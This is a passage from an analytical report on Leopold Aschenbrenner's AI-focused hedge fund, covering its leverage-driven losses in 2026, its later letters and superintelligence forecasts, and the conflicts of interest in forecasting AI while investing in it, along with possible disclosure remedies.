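| 4.0 | −40% | $67 | $495 |

The average return keeps rising with leverage because a few very lucky funds make enormous gains. The median fund does worse as leverage rises beyond 1.6 times, and at four times it loses a third of its money in a year, although its investments have a large edge.

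When a fund bets exactly twice the best amount, 3.2 in Brown's example, its long-run growth is the same as for cash. Above that, it falls further and further behind cash but never reaches zero in this model, so Brown's claim that betting twice the best amount or more guarantees "losing everything" is too strong. Real funds can lose everything, because prices sometimes jump and lenders sometimes force a sale.

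According to Brown, a fund using the best leverage would gain 439% in half a year less than once in a century. By the same formula, a fund at four times leverage would do so in about 9% of half-years, so such a gain is much more likely to come from a fund that is betting too much. But the argument depends on his assumptions about AI shares, and SanDisk's price rose to 9.6 times its December level in the same half-year. A fund could have made 439% by putting about half its money in SanDisk and borrowing nothing. Such a fund would have been lucky and badly diversified, but no lender could have forced it to sell.

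Cliff Asness, who runs AQR, wrote in an email to The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly." The Kelly criterion does account for risk, although the magazine explained the phrase as seeking the highest possible return without regard for it. But an investor has to guess the edge. If the true edge in Brown's example is 20% instead of 40%, the best leverage is 0.8, and a fund with leverage of 1.6 grows no faster than cash. Betting half the Kelly amount gives up only a quarter of the growth above cash and reduces the harm from overestimating the edge.

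### A bank run or a foreseeable failure

In the 30 July letter, Aschenbrenner compared what had happened to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability." He partly blamed short sellers who had targeted the fund's holdings, but he also wrote "We let you down this month" and took full responsibility.

The comparison to a bank run is partly right. A run can ruin a bank whose loans are sound, because depositors who expect others to withdraw have a reason to withdraw first. Traders who expected the fund to sell likewise had a reason to sell before it did. Lock-ups kept many of the fund's investors from withdrawing until at least September, but its lenders could still withdraw their credit.

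But the fund chose to depend on those lenders. Jerry Diao, who runs a coaching firm for people on Wall Street, told Son that many people had seen the collapse as "a matter of not if, but when". According to Hedgeweek, the investment bank Jefferies had already declined to act as the fund's prime broker because of concerns about the fund's hedging. Brown blamed the fund for having nobody whose job was to limit its leverage, and the banks for failing to question its concentrated bets while those bets were gaining value. He suggested that regulators ask the prime brokers about this.

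Brown also argued that the fund kept its Anthropic stake because no prime broker would lend against it, so none could seize it. Prime brokers could not seize the stake, but a fund that needs cash may still have to sell, and Aschenbrenner came within hours of selling $3.5 billion of the stake.

The jump in prices on 30 July suggests that the fund sold at an unusually bad time. It doesn't show that AI shares were cheap before the crisis, and many fell sharply again in October. With less leverage, the fund could have waited to see whether the shares were underpriced.

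### The fund since August

The losses spread to at least one of the fund's investors. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in about a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Its stake in Situational Awareness and bad bets in Asian stock markets both contributed to the loss. Jane Street said the stake was flat for the year, while the fund was up 80%. The two returns could differ this way if Jane Street had added money after some of the year's gains.

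Aschenbrenner promised in the 30 July letter that the fund would not borrow from banks again to buy shares, according to the newswire 财联社 (*“AI股神”：再也不碰杠杆了*, 2026). Its remaining public portfolio was fully paid for, so it faced no more margin calls. By 6 August the fund had made a new $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc (*Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, 2026).

The fund's reported holdings fell 92% in its next 13F filing, from $20.24 billion at the end of June to $1.58 billion at the end of September, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026). Most of the drop came from selling shares to Citadel, and the filing leaves out cash and private investments, so the fund did not lose 92% of its value. About $1 billion of the remaining holdings was call options, counted at the value of the underlying shares.

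The largest holding was a $441 million stake in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. In October, SharonAI's shares fell 58%, IREN's 41% and Nebius's 35%, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The fund may have sold before then. If it kept the whole SharonAI stake, it lost about $256 million, or roughly 2.5% of a $10 billion fund, but no lender could have forced it to sell because of that loss.

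By November, Aschenbrenner had talked to prime brokers and investors about a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0", with renewed leverage and possibly new outside money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek. Jefferies was among the banks he approached. JPMorgan, one of the fund's lenders in July, had withdrawn its credit. Nothing was final, but the plan would reverse the promise he had made less than four months earlier.

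### The November letter

Aschenbrenner's next letter, dated 24 November and more than 160 pages long, reported a 65% loss after fees for the third quarter. Since the fund lost 67% in July, it must have gained about 6% over August and September.

Dina (2026) reports in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* that the letter also set out new rules. The fund has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and closed to new money for now, and it is looking for an experienced chief risk officer. Aschenbrenner expects to short again one day and may borrow again, but less than before. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote. He had told Patel something similar in 2024 about not blowing up. Whether he keeps to it this time will depend on how much he borrows and whether the new risk officer can overrule him.

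Anthropic, the fund's best-known remaining investment, went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and at the offer price the fund's original investment had risen about 14.8-fold, according to 晓静. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) reported that the shares were about 45% above that price by 4 December. At that level, the original investment would have risen more than 21-fold. Hedgeweek reported that after the listing about 70% of the fund's portfolio was in publicly traded shares, and that Aschenbrenner told investors he might reduce the Anthropic holding.

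The losses have not made Aschenbrenner's forecast more cautious. In his 2024 essay he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, and in the letter he predicts it in 2028. He expects 2027 alone to produce roughly three years of progress at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six years, because AI is now speeding up AI research. He acknowledges that scarce chips are an important limit. AI may let researchers write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments.

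He also predicted that the leading AI laboratories' combined revenue would exceed $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, measured as an annual rate. He said professional investors expected Anthropic to reach only $120 billion to $200 billion by then. So far the wider economy has grown more slowly than he expected. He has predicted growth of more than 10%, but US output is on track to grow about 3% in 2026, according to Lutz.

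## Conflicts of interest in forecasting what one has invested in

Aschenbrenner publishes forecasts about AI while owning investments that gain value when other people believe those forecasts. This is a conflict of interest because his private interest could bias a judgement that others rely on. A surgeon who is paid per operation has the same kind of conflict when recommending surgery, even if the recommendation is right. MIT's policy for researchers (2017) likewise treats a conflict as a possible source of bias and calls for "full and prompt disclosure".

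### Talking one's book

Investors talk their book when they publicly promote a view that would raise the value of what they already hold. In the earlier example, an asset worth 5 with AGI and 1 without it costs 1.4 when other investors give AGI a 10% chance. If an essay raises their estimate to 15%, the price rises to 1.6. An author who already owned the asset makes 14% before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

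During the DeepSeek scare, the remark "Leopold says it's fine" reportedly kept a large technology fund from selling, which is the clearest sign that Aschenbrenner's opinion could affect trading. If enough funds hold on, prices fall less, which helps anyone who has just bought, as Aschenbrenner had. But Goldman heard the story from Graham Duncan, the adviser to Aschenbrenner's fund, who told it as proof of Aschenbrenner's credibility. It doesn't show that Aschenbrenner was trying to support prices, and one fund's decision would hardly have moved the largest AI stocks.

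A manager whose filings traders follow closely can push up a company's share price just by buying shares and disclosing the stake, and this is easier with smaller companies. Shares in T1 Energy, a solar manufacturer, surged after Situational Awareness disclosed a stake, according to Barchart, which also noted that traders follow the fund's filings closely. US law requires large managers to publish such holdings, so the fund wasn't promoting T1 by disclosing its stake.

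The timing of Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay is a good defence against the charge that he was promoting his own investments. Someone who plans to buy shares wants their prices to stay low, but he said publicly that markets were underpricing AI months before his fund's first filing listed any holdings. He also announced the firm in an interview released on the same day as the essay, so readers could take his interest into account. The essay probably helped him more by attracting investors than by raising share prices.

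Americans may legally promote shares they own, as long as they are honest about it. In *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could make an investment adviser tell its clients that it bought shares before recommending them as long-term investments, then sold them once the recommendation had raised the price.

The November 2026 letter poses a harder conflict-of-interest problem than the essay, because by then the fund had invested in what Aschenbrenner was writing about. In the letter, he endorsed Anthropic five days after its shares began trading. The fund had a large stake in the company, which he told investors he might reduce. He wrote the letter for those investors, but a stock analyst later posted it online, according to Dina. Someone who saw only the predictions would not know that Aschenbrenner might soon sell some of the fund's shares.

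### Motivated reasoning

A forecaster can be sincere and still be biased. On the forum LessWrong, jeffreycaruso asked what had happened to Aschenbrenner's concerns over safety (*jeffreycaruso's shortform*). One reader replied that Aschenbrenner thought making AI safe was only about as hard as making it capable, or slightly harder, and that this optimism had persuaded investors to give him money. Caruso asked the same question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers (*Caruso's quick takes*). Someone replied, a little apologetically, that Aschenbrenner's beliefs were the sort that would give him more power.

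Aschenbrenner's financial interest could bias his view of how dangerous AGI is as well as when it will arrive, because AI shares are worth little to someone who expects AGI to kill everyone.

However, his forecast predates his fund. A former colleague told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had given a talk to all of OpenAI that previewed themes of the essay. Fees can't explain why he formed those views, though they might make him slower to abandon them.

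According to his spokesperson, Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund. He therefore stood to lose more from being wrong about AGI than a commentator would. Such a stake is the usual reply to worries about motivated reasoning. It gave him a real incentive to be right, but that incentive competed with the one from fees.

Suppose a fund holds $100 of its manager's money and $900 from other investors, and the manager keeps 20% of the investors' profits, a common rate for hedge funds. The manager considers a bet with an even chance of gaining 50% or losing 60%. On average the bet loses 5%, so the investors would be better off without it. The manager's own $100 either gains $50 or loses $60, but a win also brings in a $90 fee, so the manager makes $40 on average. That average gain would fall to zero only if the manager owned half the fund. The phrase "almost all of his net worth"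 indicates how much a loss would hurt Aschenbrenner, but not what share of the fund he owned.

New investors can also reward a forecaster's confidence long before the forecast is tested. Hedgeweek's *Silicon Valley investors still backing Aschenbrenner despite hedge fund turmoil* summarises a Bloomberg report that some technology and venture capital investors tried to invest in the fund within days of its July losses. The fund told them it was not taking new money. These investors may have reasonably decided that the forecast was sound and the borrowing was the mistake. But if a manager can lose two-thirds of a fund in a month and still attract capital, being wrong harms the manager less than it seems to.

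The fund's results did not test Aschenbrenner's forecast, because its gains and losses came well before the end of 2027. A better test for bias is to compare his forecast with those of people who don't run AI funds. Some of them have moved towards his date, as the AI Futures Project's November update shows.

### Friends and family at the laboratories

Aschenbrenner knows many of the people who build the leading models. He shared an office with Patel and hosted happy hours for OpenAI and Anthropic researchers, according to Roytburg. When he married in the summer of 2026, she reported that his spouse was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. By then, Anthropic was one of the fund's largest investments. Nat Friedman, one of the fund's first backers, was leading AI products at Meta by October 2025, according to Goldman.

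Duncan saw this closeness as an advantage. He told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and his research director, Carl Shulman, were insiders building an investment vehicle around their view, rather than outsiders looking for opportunities. The worry is that an insider might also hear things other investors cannot.

US law allows people to trade on expertise. Someone who understands AI well enough to guess that laboratories will soon need more memory chips may buy shares in a memory maker. They may also combine public facts with private observations that would mean little to most investors. Trading becomes illegal when someone knowingly uses material non-public information that they, or the person who passed it on, had a duty not to use in this way. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to trade.

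Insider trading can involve a secret that comes from outside the company whose shares are traded. The Supreme Court upheld this principle in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), which concerned a lawyer who had bought shares in a company that his firm's client was planning to take over. An investor who learned in confidence that a laboratory was about to cancel a large chip order could therefore break the law by selling the chipmaker's shares. Trading on a researcher's general opinion that models were improving quickly would not normally be insider trading. SEC rules also presume that spouses owe each other a duty of confidence, so trading on a secret learned from a spouse can be illegal too.

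In August 2026, the SEC subpoenaed the fund's banks about the timing of its trades and its communications with them about borrowing, according to Landymore (2026), in *Feds Investigating Wall Street Bro After His AI Hedge Fund Imploded Spectacularly*. He noted that nobody had accused the fund of wrongdoing. Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) explained that an SEC inquiry can end without action and doesn't mean a firm is the focus of an investigation. The fund said that regulators could be expected to examine a well-known fund with such large gains and losses, and promised to cooperate. None of the reported questions concern information from AI laboratories.

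### The race with China

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics are less concerned with bias in his forecast than with its effect on AI development. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of "stoking the U.S.-China race" or raising money from AGI hype, even if the hype was justified. A former strategist in effective altruism said that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". If American officials believe that China is racing, they have a reason to speed up, which gives Chinese officials a reason to do the same.

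Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, had called the essay one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. He feared that influential people in Washington who already wanted to accelerate AI would take from it the message that the US must beat China at all costs. He told Goldman they would use the essay this way even if Aschenbrenner did not hold that view.

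Aschenbrenner himself was more cautious. He wanted the US to protect its research from theft and build a comfortable lead, so that it could slow down and take care during the most dangerous period. But a country that believes the first to build superintelligence will dominate the world militarily has a strong reason to rush if its lead shrinks to only two months.

In 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the planned fund made her nervous. She worried mainly that Aschenbrenner and his investors would gain from faster progress towards AGI, even if safety suffered. She noted that backers such as Patrick Collison seemed more interested in economic and technological progress than in the risks. She also thought that talk of a race could spoil a chance to cooperate with China.

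But she thought the essay's influence on governments would probably matter more than the fund. She had already become less worried after learning that Aschenbrenner wanted the lead to avoid a close race. She gave him credit for refusing to sign an agreement with OpenAI even though he lost his equity as a result, which suggests that money doesn't always determine his decisions. The fund might also do good, she wrote, if he gave some of its profits to AI safety or if running it improved his research. Much of the disagreement depended on whether the US and China could cooperate at all, and how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

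One reply made the opposite complaint, that a think tank inside a hedge fund might disclose too little. Having money at stake might improve its research, but its best ideas would be worth most if kept secret. It might leave out important details or say little about promising technologies it had been unable to invest in. Readers who look only for exaggeration would miss these omissions.

### Supplying capital

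The former strategist also told Goldman that "at the level of Leopold's fund, you're meaningfully providing capital" to AI. How far this is true depends on what the fund buys. When it buys listed SanDisk shares, the money goes to the seller, not to SanDisk. A higher share price can still help a company by letting it raise more money per new share and pay employees in more valuable stock, but one buyer usually has little effect on a large company. Short positions work in the other direction and may discourage investment.

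One reader who replied to Caruso used this argument to defend investing in AI, even by people who think it may well cause extinction. The reader argued that the purchase would barely affect AI progress, while being rich at such a crucial time could be very useful. Another reader accepted this for people investing their own savings but not for Aschenbrenner, because he managed other people's money and most of the profit would go to them. Unless those investors also planned to spend their profits on safety, the good he did with his own share would have to make up for the effect of the whole fund.

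The argument about listed shares doesn't apply to the fund's venture investments. Barchart reports that the fund invested with Jane Street in MatX, which designs AI chips, and Fluidstack, which provides computing power for AI. A young company usually raises venture capital by selling new shares, so the money pays for its engineers and equipment. The private Anthropic stake would have had the same effect if the fund bought new shares, but not if it bought existing shares from an earlier investor. The capital objection is much stronger for these private investments than for the memory makers that dominated the fund's filings.

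### Disclosure and other remedies

After the dot-com crash, investigators found that some Wall Street analysts had publicly recommended shares they mocked in private. The SEC responded in 2003 with Regulation AC, which requires analysts at brokers and dealers to certify that a research report reflects their personal views. They must also state whether any of their pay depends on the specific views in the report. If it does, they must give the details and warn that this could influence them.

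Regulation AC doesn't cover a general essay about AGI or a hedge fund manager's letters to investors. If it did, Aschenbrenner could presumably sign the first statement, since he has bet most of his wealth on his forecast. But someone whose reasoning is biased by a financial interest can also sign that statement honestly, because it only certifies that he believes what he writes. The second statement would be more useful, because readers would learn from it how the author gains if they agree.

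The fund's regular filings don't show readers all of its current holdings. When the November letter appeared, the latest filing covered the end of September. The Anthropic stake was still private then, so it did not have to be listed. Each public forecast could begin with a sentence disclosing what the author owns, what they are betting against and whether they plan to trade soon.

Organisations that study AI have gone further in some respects:

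| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Investments and other conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Accepts no funding from them, but uses free access to their models | Discloses conflicts it cannot remove in its reports on companies |
| Epoch AI | Accepts paid work and discloses who sponsors its research | Invests part of its own funds in chip and AI stocks |

METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but its donors include people from Jane Street, the trading firm that invested in Situational Awareness.

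Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains on its funding page, *Support us*, that it owns AI stocks because they pay off when its work matters most, which amounts to mission hedging. Shulman gave the group $100,000 in 2023, and Aschenbrenner gave it $200,000 for a pilot benchmark in January 2025. These gifts are small compared with the roughly $48 million it has received from its largest donor since 2022. Epoch AI has also worked for investment firms, including Bridgewater. Its stock holdings give it a milder version of Aschenbrenner's conflict of interest, but readers can take this into account because the group discloses them.

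Other organisations forbid certain conflicts. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out work where Apollo's pay would depend on the result. Transformer, an AI news outlet, bars its staff in *Editorial standards and ethics* from owning shares in companies they cover or in funds focused on AI. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. A fund manager could hardly adopt these rules, because his job is to invest in what he has studied.

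A holding period would be easier to adopt. If forecasters promised not to sell an investment for, say, six months after publicly promoting it, they would gain less from a brief jump in its price. But they would also have a reason to keep the public optimistic for six months. And because lenders can demand cash at any time, a fund that borrows heavily may be unable to keep the promise, as Situational Awareness would have been in July 2026.

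Separating research from trading would help with confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of access, the strictest limited to a small group within the organisation. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, bans its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. Such barriers were hard to build in a fund with eight employees whose founder was both its main forecaster and its main investor. The fund is larger now, and Dina reports that it has hired a chief compliance officer, Kimberly Summe. The fund could also set the dates and amounts of any sales of Anthropic shares in advance, while it had no inside information. SEC rules offer some legal protection for such plans.

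None of these measures would test the accuracy of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, but he could allow that by publishing probabilities for someone else to score. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared his 2024 predictions with the evidence available by May 2026, but phrases such as "strikingly plausible" are harder to mark right or wrong than probabilities. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 would score 0.09 if it did and 0.49 if it didn't. One score is weak evidence, but dozens of forecasts would show whether he was usually too confident, regardless of his fund's returns.
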